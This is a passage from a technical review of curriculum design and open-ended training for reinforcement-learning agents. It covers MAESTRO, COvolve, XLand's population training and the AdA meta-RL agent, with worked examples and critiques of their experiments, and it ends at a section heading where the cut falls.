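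The assumption that opponents know the level is also questionable in LaserTag, where each opponent is an old copy of the student and sees only the 5×5 patch in front of it. The justification is that each opponent's archive fills with levels on which that opponent gives the student trouble. An opponent that always turns left, for example, will end up on maps where turning left is the right move, so to the student it seems to know the map. But this requires the pool to contain a suitable opponent for every level, and a handful of old copies of one agent probably does not.

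The proof also has a gap. It assumes that the opponent causing the most regret on a level is the one that holds the student to the lowest return. These can be different opponents, because regret also depends on how well the best policy would have done against each one.

In a version of rock-paper-scissors where scissors beating paper counts double, the equilibrium strategy plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. It breaks even on average against every opponent. Its regret against an opponent that always plays paper is 2, since always playing scissors would have earned 2. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret instead plays scissors half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, which gives it a regret of 1.25 against each of the three moves. That policy loses an average of 0.25 per round to an opponent that always plays rock,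 so it is not an equilibrium strategy, even though the game has only one level, with no hidden features. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy also has the smallest worst-case regret, because the best possible return is the same against every fixed move.

Neither game that Samvelyan and colleagues used meets the corollary's conditions, because players in both see only part of the state, and the rewards in the racing game do not sum to zero. The theory explains why the design is reasonable, but the evidence for using MAESTRO has to come from the experiments.

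### Results in LaserTag and racing

Samvelyan and colleagues compared MAESTRO with six baselines. Each chooses levels by domain randomisation or robust PLR, and opponents by self-play, fictitious self-play or prioritised fictitious self-play. All six choose levels independently of which opponent the student will face.

They trained ten LaserTag agents with each method for 40,000 updates, which took about seven days per agent on one graphics processor. In the racing game, they trained five agents per method for 4,500 updates, which took about 15 days per agent. They tested the agents on 13 human-designed LaserTag levels and 21 Formula 1 tracks. For each pair of methods, every agent trained with one method played every agent trained with the other five times on each level or track. That makes 10 × 10 × 5 × 13 = 6,500 games of LaserTag and 5 × 5 × 5 × 21 = 2,625 races per pair.

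MAESTRO had the highest average return in the LaserTag tournament. The self-play baselines led early in training, which Samvelyan and colleagues attribute to more frequent policy updates, but MAESTRO soon overtook them. In the races, it beat each of the six baselines over the full set of tracks and spent less time on the grass. The baselines with PLR did better than those with domain randomisation. The paper and its appendix plot the returns and win rates with error bars but don't give the values, so the exact size of the lead is hard to state. The thousands of games come from only five or ten training runs per method. All the agents in a game also share the same network design and learning algorithm, which makes a tournament among them a limited test of strength.

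An ablation gives more direct evidence for choosing the opponent by its levels. Samvelyan and colleagues replaced this rule in MAESTRO with uniform random selection in one version and selection by win rate in another, keeping the separate archives in both. Over ten runs, the full method learned faster and produced more robust agents than either version. They did not test a version with one shared archive, so the experiment does not show how much the separate archives contribute.

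MAESTRO's student also beat specialist agents trained only on the test level, which it had never seen. The comparison used four LaserTag levels and three Formula 1 tracks, and all agents trained for the same number of updates. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest that varied training helps agents explore and reduces overfitting to one opponent. In a LaserTag maze, for example, a beginner may play many rounds without finding its opponent and so get no reward to learn from, whereas MAESTRO's student has also practised on maps where meetings are common. Specialists might not lose if they trained for longer or against better-chosen opponents.

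The levels that MAESTRO selected during training support the argument for choosing the environment and the opponent together. At first, the grids grew larger and their walls denser as the student learned to navigate mazes. Once stronger opponents entered the pool, large mazes produced less regret, and MAESTRO moved towards small, dense ones, where the student still has to navigate but meets its opponent sooner and more often. The PLR baselines also favoured dense walls but did not shrink the grid as much. On the race tracks, MAESTRO moved towards layouts with many notches and enclosed areas but less pronounced winding, which may leave more room for the cars to compete.

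The method trains a single policy. Every opponent is an earlier version of the student, so the pool will never contain a style of play that the student didn't adopt at some point in training, however carefully the system chooses from it. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest training several distinct policies at once as future work.

### Later work in competitive games

Recent studies of competitive games do little to test MAESTRO's claim because they usually vary the level or the opponent without selecting the two together. Samvelyan's thesis repeats the original experiments. *Syllabus* (2024), which presents a software library for training curricula, returned to LaserTag to compare self-play, fictitious self-play and prioritised fictitious self-play. After 4,000 updates, a tenth of the training in the MAESTRO experiments, the three methods did equally well against a fixed random agent. That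 opponent is probably too weak to reveal differences between them, and the run may have been too short for old opponents to matter.

In *TABX*, Lee, Oh and Lee (2026) built a fast simulator of team battles and used it to train agents with domain randomisation, two forms of PLR, ACCEL and selection by learnability. The generator varies the terrain and the units' abilities, while the opposing team follows a fixed script at novice level. The simulator also has settings for the script's skill, so a generator could vary the opponent along with the terrain, but the experiments do not test this or MAESTRO.

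*Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) trains drones to chase and evade each other, drawing opponents from a pool. It spreads 70 per cent of the sampling weight evenly across the pool and distributes the other 30 per cent by the square of each opponent's difficulty. It does not select arenas by how hard they are against a given opponent, though it tests the drones in two arenas. The trained pursuer caught one hand-designed evader in 71 per cent of games, both in a small arena and in a larger one with more time. The trained evader escaped a hand-designed pursuer in 68 per cent of games in the small arena and 86 per cent in the large one.

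In *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), the level and the opponent are almost the same thing. A learned generator creates attacking units, a team of agents defends against them, and both sides keep learning. The attackers came to use one coordinated tactic in 98.2 per cent of episodes, and the defenders learned to spread out in 92.6 per cent. Training against a fixed random opponent produced less elaborate play. But a random opponent is a weak baseline, and the comparison cannot show whether choosing the level and the opponent together is better than choosing each well separately.

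Another approach computes opponents instead of selecting them. *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* (2025) studies pursuit and evasion games in which players move between the nodes of a graph. It uses dynamic programming to compute equilibrium play for the training graphs, then tests the learned policy on unseen graphs. With six pursuers, the policy did better on the test graphs than on the training graphs. A computed equilibrium gives each level a strong opponent without a pool or an estimate of regret, but only in games small enough to solve.

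The same gap exists for language models. Li and colleagues reviewed earlier systems that train language models in generated environments and found none that used two-player zero-sum games or self-play. Their system, GameSmith, generates such games, but its student models practise against themselves.

### Return instead of regret in a cooperative game

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) compares its method directly with MAESTRO in Overcooked, a cooperative game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn a joint reward for the dishes they deliver. The method keeps MAESTRO's pool and separate archives but selects for the lowest return instead of the highest regret, so the student practises most with the partners and kitchens that gave it the worst results.

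The researchers generated 6,000 kitchens for training and tested the agents on five new ones, pairing them with a program that an earlier study had fitted to human play. The version based on return scored higher than MAESTRO, robust PLR and domain randomisation in all five kitchens. Robust PLR also improved when they switched its score from regret to return. These results are averages over three training runs.

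You et al. argue that regret suits zero-sum games but doesn't adequately measure how well two partners coordinate. Their method of generating kitchens probably matters too, because a path-finding check removed layouts in which an agent could not reach the equipment. This made a low return less likely to mean an impossible task. LaserTag's generator has no such check, so low returns there could come from sealed-off maps or from opponents that nobody can beat on certain levels.

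### Can varied levels replace varied co-players?

Varying only the levels and training the student through self-play is simpler than keeping a pool and an archive for each member. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tried this in cooperative games, with surprisingly good results.

Jha and colleagues began with a small grid on which two agents must reach two different green squares. An agent that trains with itself on one fixed grid may settle on a convention such as "red goes up, blue goes down". It then fails with a separately trained partner that has settled on the reverse. Jha and colleagues instead placed the agents and the green squares at random in every episode. The resulting agents scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on the original grid, where perfect play would score 0.955, although they had not trained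 on that grid.

They then built a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable Overcooked kitchens. One agent, called CEC, trained across these kitchens in self-play. The agents it was compared with each trained on a single kitchen. For example, Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with a pool of partners saved at different stages of their learning. E3T adds randomness to the partner's behaviour and learns to predict the partner's actions. Every method used three billion training steps per agent.

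On the five standard kitchens, CEC cooperated better with unfamiliar partners than the baselines did, even though only the baselines had trained on those kitchens. On 100 newly generated kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero. When Jha and colleagues trained CEC further on one standard kitchen, it did better there but worse on the new ones.

Jha and colleagues also asked 80 people to play with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. With human partners, CEC scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T, which had trained in those kitchens. People still rated CEC as less frustrating and better at adapting to them, and it bumped into them least often. The researchers suggest that CEC had learned a general habit of keeping out of the way, which helps in almost any kitchen and with almost any partner.

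This is good evidence that training on varied levels can provide some of the benefit of training with varied partners. It does not show that varied partners add nothing, because the rival agents that trained with many partners each trained in only one kitchen. A comparison with an agent trained with many partners in many kitchens would be more informative.

The result also may not carry over to competition. In a cooperative game, self-play stops producing new situations once both copies have found a convention that works, since neither gains by changing it. Random kitchens disrupt such conventions. In a zero-sum game, self-play already rewards each copy for finding new ways to beat the other, so the opponent's play varies more even without random environments. A habit such as giving way will usually help both partners in a cooperative game, but an opponent gains when the student fails and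 may learn to exploit the habit.

The baseline in the MAESTRO experiments that combines random levels with self-play is a rough competitive counterpart to CEC. It lost to MAESTRO in both games, but MAESTRO also selects its levels by regret, so the difference cannot all be due to its opponents.

### COvolve: environments against policies

*COvolve* extends the joint curriculum by treating the environments themselves as one side of a zero-sum game. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 writes both sides as Python programs. The environment programs describe mazes, obstacle courses or city traffic, and the other programs are policies for getting through them. The paper calls both sets populations, although a program doesn't change once it has been added.

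Each round has four steps:

1. The language model writes several variations on an existing policy, and the system keeps the one that does best in the newest environment.
2. The system runs every stored policy in every stored environment, 100 times each, and records the success rates in a payoff matrix.
3. It computes the mixture of policies whose success rate in its worst environment is as high as possible.
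4. The language model writes several variations on the newest environment, and the system keeps the one in which that mixture does worst.

If mᵢⱼ is the success rate of policy i in environment j, and pᵢ is the probability of using policy i, the mixture in step 3 is

p* = arg max_p min_j Σᵢ pᵢmᵢⱼ.

Suppose an old policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time in a maze with doors and 20 per cent in one with narrow passages, while the newest policy succeeds 30 per cent of the time in the first and 80 per cent in the second. Using only the newest policy gives a worst-case success rate of 30 per cent, and choosing between the two by coin toss raises it to 50 per cent. The equilibrium mixture uses the old policy with probability 5/12 and succeeds 55 per cent of the time in both mazes. The agent draws one policy at the start of each episode and keeps it to the end.

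COvolve is PSRO with environments in place of opponents. Unlike MAESTRO, which selects environments by high regret, COvolve selects them by low success. This would normally favor impossible environments, so COvolve excludes them with hand-written checks, such as a search that confirms there is a route to the goal.

To measure forgetting, the researchers compared the equilibrium mixture with the newest policy alone and with a uniform draw from all the stored policies. The newest policy tended to do worse in earlier environments, while the equilibrium mixture held its performance as the collection grew. Each run produces its own environments, so the paper shows one representative run and a second in the appendix instead of an average. The test also favours the mixture, since the system computes it to do well in the same environments the researchers use for testing. There was little forgetting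 to prevent in the main maze run, where the newest policy already had the best average of any single policy over the whole collection.

Tests on environments from outside the system are more informative. The figures are average scores over two runs, with a maximum of 1.

| Test environment | Newest policy | Uniform mixture | Equilibrium mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
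| Maze with a key and a door | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Driving in an unfamiliar town | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The uniform mixture did badly because it keeps using weak policies from early rounds. The equilibrium mixture had no advantage over the newest policy in the mazes, which were easier than the training mazes. In the driving test, the equilibrium mixture was ahead by 0.09, but there were only two runs, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.09. COvolve's equilibrium therefore seems useful for retaining old skills, but there is much less evidence that it helps in new environments.

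COvolve's policies never play each other. The driving simulator has other cars, which the language model can make brake abruptly or run red lights, but their behaviour is part of the environment's code. They do not learn or try to win. A version for competitive games would have to test every policy against every opponent in every environment. With ten of each, there would be 1,000 combinations instead of the 100 pairs of policy and environment. At 100 games per combination, filling in the table would take 100,000 games.

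## Training a population while its tasks change

MAESTRO selects tasks for a single student, whereas XLand's 2021 training process trains several agents at once and gives each its own changing distribution of tasks. This process, the first large-scale example of the approach, works on three timescales. Reinforcement learning updates each agent's network every few seconds. Over hours, the system changes the agents' tasks and replaces agents that have fallen behind. Over days, a new generation of agents replaces the last.

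In XLand, the agents in the population play with co-players from a separate opponent pool, which contains a player that does nothing, a player that acts at random, and frozen copies of the best agent from each earlier generation. The agents never play each other and compete only for their places in the population.

### Choosing tasks for each agent

The generator proposes a world, the co-players and a goal for each player. It spreads the games over different degrees of competitiveness and balance, because random formulas almost never produce a fully competitive game. Many of the worlds come from an earlier run in which a single agent learned to find a yellow object. Like POET, that run mutated existing worlds and kept a new one if the agent scored in at least one of 100 attempts but in fewer than half.

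Most proposals are still too easy or too hard for a particular agent. The system therefore has the agent play each proposed task ten times, has a policy that acts at random do the same, and accepts the task only if it passes three tests. If R is the agent's return and R_rand is the random policy's, the tests are:

1. The agent has not mastered the task: P(R > s) < p.
2. The agent does better than the random policy: P(R > R_rand + d) > q.
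3. The task is not easy for the random policy: average R_rand < c.

Stooke and colleagues give s = 450, p = 0.1, d = 2, q = 0.9 and c = 5 as examples, on a scale where returns run from 0 to 900. With ten plays, these values mean that the agent must never score above 450 and must beat the random policy by more than 2 points every time. Four invented tasks show the effect:

| Task | Agent's returns | Random policy's returns | Outcome |
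|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a sphere that nobody can reach | 0 | 0 | Rejected: agent no better than random |
| Be near a cube that starts beside the player | 100 to 400 | 60 on average | Rejected: easy for the random policy |
| Hold a sphere while the opponent stands still | 600 to 850 | 0 | Rejected: mastered |
| Hold a sphere that the opponent keeps taking | 50 to 300 | 0 | Accepted |

Unlike regret, these tests need no estimate of the best possible return. But they limit training to tasks where the agent already scores, so they reject both impossible tasks and solvable ones that the agent always fails. Stooke and colleagues suggest that an older copy of the agent could replace the random policy, which would show whether the agent has recently got better or worse at the task.

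The thresholds in the actual runs started much looser. An agent had to beat the random policy by more than 7.5 points in at least one of the ten plays, and a task counted as mastered only if the agent scored above 375 in all ten.

### Comparing agents on unlike games

The system has to compare agents across thousands of games to decide which to keep, and average reward is a poor measure. Suppose the best known play earns 800 points in one game and 20 in another. Agent A scores 800 and 0, while agent B scores 700 and 20. A has the higher average, 400 to B's 360, although it fails completely at the second game. Comparing agents by their worst game also fails, because a single impossible game gives every agent a worst score of 0.

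Stooke and colleagues instead divide an agent's performance on each game by the best performance that any mixture of the agents trained so far can achieve:

score(π, g) = perf(π, g) / max_π′ perf(π′, g).

Here g is the player's goal, and perf is the agent's average return over many worlds when the co-players and their goals are those that give it the lowest return. The denominator is the value of a Nash equilibrium among the existing agents. In the example, A now scores 1 and 0, and B scores 0.875 and 1.

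The system then computes the percentiles of an agent's scores across games. A 10th percentile of 0.3 means the agent scores 0.3 or less on about a tenth of the games and at least 0.3 on the rest. Only the percentiles from 0 to 50 count, so an agent cannot make up for failures by excelling at its best games. For example, an agent that plays 49 per cent of the games perfectly and scores 0 on the others gets 0 at every percentile that counts.

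One agent counts as better than another only if it is at least as good at every percentile and better at one or more. This rule leaves many pairs unranked, since each agent may be ahead at some percentiles.

### Copying agents along with their thresholds

Population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares agents to adjust their hyperparameters during training. Hyperparameters are settings that ordinary training leaves fixed, such as how far the weights move in one update. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version, in which the system regularly ranks the agents, replaces the bottom quarter with copies of the top quarter, and slightly changes the copies' hyperparameters.

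In XLand, the five thresholds are hyperparameters too, so each agent carries its own definition of a useful task. From the third generation onwards, replacement works as follows:

1. Every 100 million steps, the system compares the agents' 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles on a set of validation tasks that it keeps out of training.
2. It looks for pairs in which one agent is at least as good at all three percentiles and its three scores add up to over 1 per cent more. If there are several, it takes the pair with the largest ratio.
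3. The weaker agent receives the stronger one's weights, hyperparameters and current training tasks.
4. Each copied hyperparameter then has a 50 per cent chance of changing. The required lead over the random policy, d, goes up or down by a factor of 1.2, for example, and the probabilities p and q move by 0.1.

If q falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the agent can train on tasks where it beats the random policy in only nine of ten plays. After a replacement, the new copy cannot be replaced for 250 million steps, which gives its new thresholds time to have an effect.

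Take three agents with these scores:

| Percentile | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 20th | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 50th | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Sum | 1.40 | 1.55 | 1.50 |

B has the highest sum but cannot replace A, because it is worse than A at the 10th percentile. C can replace A, because it is no worse than A at any percentile and its sum is 7 per cent higher. Neither B nor C can replace the other.

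Admitting easy tasks doesn't help an agent in this comparison, because the scores come from the validation tasks. A set of thresholds spreads only if its agent becomes more broadly capable. But the comparison leaves out everything below the 10th percentile, so an agent can replace another even if it fails completely at more of the hardest games.

### Five generations

An XLand agent starting from scratch rarely finds a reward by chance, so Stooke and colleagues trained five populations in succession and changed the objective along the way.

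In the first two generations, agents learned through "self reward-play", which rewards an agent alternately for reaching its goal and for undoing it. If the goal is to hold a purple sphere, the agent earns a point for picking it up, another for letting go, and another for picking it up again. The reward at step t is |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|, where r is the ordinary reward of 0 or 1. The discount factor drops to 0 after each success, so the agent tries only to reach the next change as quickly as possible. Self reward-play removes a reason for agents to leave their surroundings alone. Agents cannot observe their reward directly, and under the ordinary reward, an agent that disturbs its surroundings risks losing points it is already collecting.

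These two generations used participation to decide which agents to replace. Participation is the share of tasks in which an agent gets reward on at least one step. The last three generations used the ordinary reward and the percentile rule.

Each generation after the first begins with new networks and learns from the previous generation's best agent through distillation. For the first four billion steps, an extra training term pulls the new agent's action probabilities towards the old agent's:

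(1 − rₜ₋₁) · KL(π_teacher, π).

The factor in front sets the term to zero whenever the agent has just received a reward. The new agent therefore copies how its teacher finds rewarding situations but learns on its own what to do in them.

The previous best agent also joins the opponent pool and the group of agents that sets the denominator of the normalised score. Later generations therefore face stronger co-players and a stricter standard in validation.

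### Results on held-out tasks

The test set combines 1,678 world-game pairs with seven co-players, making 11,746 tasks. None of the worlds or games appears in training. The co-players are the inactive player, the random player and agents from earlier stages of the project, some of which had trained only on simpler tasks.

| | Participation | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| After generation 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
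| After generation 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

After two generations of self reward-play, the agent earned some reward on almost every task, but often only a little. The next three generations mainly raised the low scores.

A median above 100 per cent is possible because the test set measures every generation against the same reference players, which do not include the final agent. Such a median means that the agent beat the best mixture of those players on more than half the games, but it does not show that the agent was close to perfect play. The agent's absolute score averaged 585 points on 42 tasks that people had designed. Nobody can score more than 900, so this is at least 65 per cent of the best possible result.

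Stooke and colleagues examined the test tasks on which the agent never scored and judged them all impossible even for a person. Most required making an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one a physics bug had put the object out of reach. The agent also failed a hand-designed task in which it could have led the co-player to the right floor, because the co-player follows it around. After 30 minutes of further training on that kind of task, the agent could consistently lead the co-player there.

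### What happens without each part

In an experiment that resembled the third generation and ran for 20 billion steps, removing the three tests used to select tasks lowered the 10th-percentile score by about 65 per cent. Replacing population-based training with eight agents that kept their initial hyperparameters lowered the best agent's score by about 20 per cent. When the network component that compares the options in a goal was also replaced, the score fell by roughly another 30 per cent.

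The tests and self reward-play both help at the start of training. Agents trained with both reached 84 per cent participation after 16 billion steps. Removing either one reduced participation significantly, and agents trained with neither did not learn anything useful.

Stooke and colleagues kept training the fourth generation alongside the fifth to find out whether a new generation was worth starting. The fifth overtook the fourth, even with equal training time. The fifth had a teacher, new networks and an additional co-player, so the comparison does not show which of these helped.

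The plots for these experiments show the spread between agents in a population, not between repeated runs. The 65 per cent gap is probably too large to be chance, but the 20 per cent gain from population-based training is less certain. Even if that gain is real, better thresholds may not explain all of it. Doulazmi and colleagues trained populations of simulated robots with identical, fixed hyperparameters and found that copying the best agents could still improve the results, because copying spreads the gains of agents that got lucky while exploring.

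### The drift towards harder opponents

From the third generation onwards, the accepted tasks had stronger co-players and goals that were more competitive and offered fewer options. Agents also had to change more of their surroundings before they could score. Nobody programmed these changes. They probably arose because an agent soon masters games against an opponent that stands still, so the system rejects those games but still accepts the same ones against a capable opponent. The opponent pool also gains a stronger member with each generation, which would raise the average strength of opponents even without selection. Stooke and colleagues plotted these changes for only one agent per population.

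The final agent's scores relative to the reference players were also highest on the more competitive games. In a separate experiment, Stooke and colleagues saved 13 copies of the agent during the fifth generation and had each copy play hide-and-seek against every other in 1,000 worlds. Later copies were better at both hiding and seeking, with no sign of the forgetting that often occurs in self-play. The copies had never trained against each other or on hide-and-seek, so the skills must have come from other tasks.

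### Costs compared with training one student

Each XLand agent used eight of Google's TPUv3 chips and processed about 50,000 steps per second. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation experienced 200 billion steps over 3.4 million tasks. At that speed, 200 billion steps take about 46 days, or 370 chip-days, for each agent in the population. Selecting tasks also takes a lot of compute, because the agent and the random policy each play every proposed task ten times. This takes 18,000 steps per proposal, including the ones that the system rejects.

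None of the experiments compares the population with a single agent given the same total computation. The version without population-based training still had eight agents, so comparing against it measures only the value of copying and mutation. Task selection, which mattered most, works just as well with one agent.

Copying agents can also harm training. Doulazmi and colleagues compared ordinary population-based training with 32 agents that kept their random initial hyperparameters. Population-based training was ahead or about level on most of five robot-control tasks after 50 million steps, but behind on four of the five after a billion. It had favoured settings that brought quick gains, and repeated copying had made the agents too similar. Replacing agents less often helped. XLand replaces agents much less often than the million-step schedule in that comparison, which may be why it avoided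 the problem.

Dennis and colleagues objected to POET's hand-set limits. XLand only partly addresses this objection, because population-based training can adjust the thresholds of its tests, but humans still choose what the tests measure. The tests use raw returns, although Stooke and colleagues reject them for comparing agents. If the best possible policy scores only 100 points in a game, an agent that plays it perfectly will never reach a mastery threshold of 450, so the game can stay in training indefinitely even though the agent's regret is zero.

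The normalised score has a different weakness in that it depends on which agents already exist. If an agent earns 240 points on a game where the best known play earns 300, it scores 80 per cent. If a later agent earns 400, the first agent's score falls to 60 per cent, although it plays the same way. If no agent has discovered a good strategy, a mediocre agent can score 100 per cent. A fixed test set makes generations comparable, as in the table of results, but its reference players become easier to beat as training continues.

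### Later systems

Most later work has kept XLand's changing tasks but dropped its population. The AdA agent in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* combines meta-RL with a curriculum and distillation. XLand-MiniGrid, a grid-world version of XLand, runs thousands of environments in parallel on one graphics processor, so experiments with XLand-style tasks no longer need a large cluster. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses XLand-MiniGrid.

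Systems built on language models also tend to train one learner. *GenEnv* (2025) rewards its environment generator according to how often a single agent succeeds. *Agent-World* (2026) tests an agent in held-out environments and generates new tasks to address the weaknesses found there. Google DeepMind (2025) trains SIMA 2, an agent for virtual worlds, on tasks and estimated rewards from its Gemini model, then uses the stored experience to train later generations of the agent. *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* (2025) calls training a single model the dominant practice and argues for populations, on the grounds that one training partner cannot represent all the strategies an agent may meet.

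In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) trained a population of four "teachers" that write programming problems and four "students" that solve them. All eight share one frozen language model with seven billion parameters, and each trains only a small set of additional weights. A teacher's reward is the share of its student's attempts that fail, or zero if they all fail, so teachers get no reward for impossible problems. Every ten updates, the system replaces the weakest teacher and the weakest student with mutated or combined copies of stronger ones. Because the agents share most of their computation, training all eight took only 1.31 times as long as training one.

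The single model in the comparison wrote problems for itself and drifted towards trivial ones that it could always solve. The population's problems became more complex, and its members averaged higher scores on later tests, with 27.0 per cent against 17.3 on a set of competitive programming problems and 38.2 against 34.1 across seven mathematics benchmarks. Each member had as much training as the single model, so the population had about eight times as much in total. One teacher with one student also avoided the drift and beat the single model on most of the benchmarks. Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from separating the teacher and student roles, which takes only two learners.

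## Meta-reinforcement learning for unfamiliar tasks

Varied training prepares an agent for a new game only if the agent can see what the game requires. If a rule is hidden, the agent has to experiment during play to discover it. Meta-RL trains agents to do this by giving them several attempts at each task.

### Several attempts at one task

In memory-based meta-RL, a training episode works like this:

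1. The system picks a task and a number of attempts, k.
2. The agent plays the task once, which is one trial.
3. The world returns to its starting state, but the agent keeps its memory of what it saw, did and earned.
4. After k trials the episode ends, and the system clears the memory.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights to raise the reward from the whole episode.

Some papers swap the meanings of "trial" and "episode". At test time the agent's weights stay fixed, so any improvement from one trial to the next has to come from its memory.

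The objective is the expected return over all k trials:

J(π) = E[ Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ Σₜ₌₁ᵀ γ^((i−1)T + t − 1) rᵢₜ ].

Here rᵢₜ is the reward at step t of trial i, and T is the length of a trial. The average is over tasks and values of k. The policy π chooses each action using everything that has happened since the episode began, including earlier trials.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, which introduced AdA, includes a test game called Wrong Pair Disappears. The player has to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One hidden rule creates the cube when the right objects meet, and another destroys objects the player needs. In a simplified version, the player has a sphere and two pyramids, one black and one purple. The sphere and the black pyramid turn into the cube, while the sphere and the purple pyramid both vanish. Each trial lasts 300 steps, and the player earns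 a point for every step spent holding the cube.

- **Trial 1.** The agent carries the sphere to the purple pyramid, and both disappear. Without a sphere it can't make the cube, so it scores 0.
- **Trial 2.** The sphere is back, and the agent remembers what happened. It tries the black pyramid, gets the cube and holds it for the last 100 steps, scoring 100.
- **Trial 3.** The agent goes straight to the right pair and holds the cube for 220 steps, scoring 220.

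The total reward for the episode is 320 points, ignoring discounting. An agent whose memory was wiped after every trial would have to guess each time and could make the same mistake three times. The first experiment scored no points, but it made the later points easier to get. Because training maximises reward over the whole episode, it favours weights that lead the agent to try something informative and remember the result.

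### How AdA was built

AdA trains in XLand 2.0, whose production rules can be hidden from the player. Its pool of 25 billion tasks combines 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. To build a single-player game, the generator picks a goal and adds a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger in order. It also adds up to ten irrelevant objects and some dead-end rules that can use up something the player needs. Finally, it hides a random selection of the rule information.

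At each step, AdA receives a camera image, the goal, the visible parts of the rules, its last action and reward, and the time and number of trials left. Its memory is a Transformer-XL, a network that uses attention to look up earlier moments. The standard memory covers about 1,800 steps, or six trials of the maximum length. A plain recurrent network has to compress the past into one fixed-size state, and the team found that it could not adapt in these tasks. Adding attention to the recurrent network recovered most of the Transformer's performance.

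Large networks also needed help at the start of training, so AdA used distillation for its first four billion steps, as in the original XLand but from a smaller teacher. Without a teacher, a Transformer with 265 million parameters did much worse than one with 23 million, but with a teacher it did clearly better. Distillation helped even when the teacher and student were the same size and the comparison counted the teacher's training. The team suspects that networks form poor internal representations early in training and that a new network with a teacher can avoid them.

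The single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps. Training the teacher and then AdA took five weeks on 64 of Google's TPUv3 chips, and AdA was still improving at the end.

### Choosing tasks for an agent that adapts

The team compared three ways of choosing tasks from the pool. Uniform sampling draws them at random. No-op filtering adapts the tests from the original XLand by replacing the random policy with one that does nothing, and it also requires the agent's results to vary between attempts. The third method is Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), with an archive of 1,000 tasks.

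No-op filtering and PLR both produced much better agents than uniform sampling, on the first attempt and after several. PLR outperformed no-op filtering, especially when the agent had many trials. For the same amount of computation, no-op filtering was slightly better at first, but PLR overtook it. The team ran each version only once because it had seen little variation between runs. With single runs, the large gap between uniform sampling and the other two methods is more reliable than the smaller gap between no-op filtering and PLR.

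PLR's advantage over many trials may come from how it scores tasks. No-op filtering judges the agent on single trials, so it cannot tell whether the agent would have worked the task out on a later attempt. AdA's version of PLR uses the last trial of the episode. Its score starts from the size of the value network's prediction error, ignoring the sign, averaged over the steps of that trial. Two invented tasks show why the choice of trial matters:

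| Task | Error in trial 1 | Error in trial 2 | Error in trial 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Averaging over trials favours task A, which the agent has figured out by trial 3, while scoring by the last trial favours task B, where the agent still predicts badly after two attempts. High error in the first trial may just mean that the agent is exploring, as it should. The team found that scoring by the last trial gave better results than scoring by the first trial or the average.

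Episodes with few trials tend to end with larger errors because the agent has had less time to learn. The system therefore normalizes each score by subtracting the mean error for that trial number and dividing by the standard deviation of those errors.

Repeated trials also let training remove some regret that would be unavoidable in a single trial. With only one attempt at a T-maze, the agent can only guess which side the goal is on. If the goal stays on the same side for the whole episode, the first trial reveals that side, and an agent with memory should make no mistakes from the second trial onwards. Once the agent has learned to use that information, the maze will no longer be selected by its last-trial score. If the goal moves at random between trials, the agent still has to guess each time, and training can't remove the resulting regret.

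### Gains over repeated trials

The team tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks. The score is AdA's last-trial reward divided by the best last-trial reward of a copy of AdA that had trained further on the test tasks. A score of 1 means AdA matched that copy, which may not play perfectly.

AdA improved with more trials on over 80 per cent of the tasks. The biggest gain came between one trial and two. Scores kept rising up to 13 trials, although AdA had never trained with more than six. On its first attempt, it did as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt did not reduce its zero-shot performance.

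The agents stopped improving after 13 trials. Agents trained on up to 24 trials with a longer memory kept adapting in episodes of more than 30 minutes. A longer memory alone did not help, because the agents had never needed to use it.

The paper describes AdA's early behaviour as "hypothesis-driven exploration", and on Wrong Pair Disappears AdA does try different combinations before settling on one. But it scored the same on its first trial whether it had one trial or eight. An agent that planned its experiments might give up some reward on the first of eight trials to learn more for the other seven. The team suggests that doing so may never increase total reward in XLand 2.0, or that training discouraged it, because rewards in early trials count too and discounting shrinks later ones. AdA clearly uses what it discovers, but there is less evidence that it adjusts how much it explores to the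 time available.

### Comparison with people

The team also compared AdA with 100 human players on 30 hand-designed single-player tasks. The players first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and the game's mechanics. People can't clear their memories between episodes, so each person attempted each test task with only one value of k (1, 2, 3, 5 or 8). This gave about 19 results for every combination of task and k.

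Median scores rose with more trials for both AdA and human players, and AdA's rose at least as steeply, especially over the first few trials. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the rate of improvement is a fairer comparison than the scores. People solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which rarely happens in the training tasks. AdA alone solved some others, probably because they demanded precise control.

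AdA needed about as many attempts as people did to learn a new XLand task, but it had already trained on XLand for 100 billion steps, while the human players had practised on 23 tasks.

### AdA's multi-agent training was cooperative

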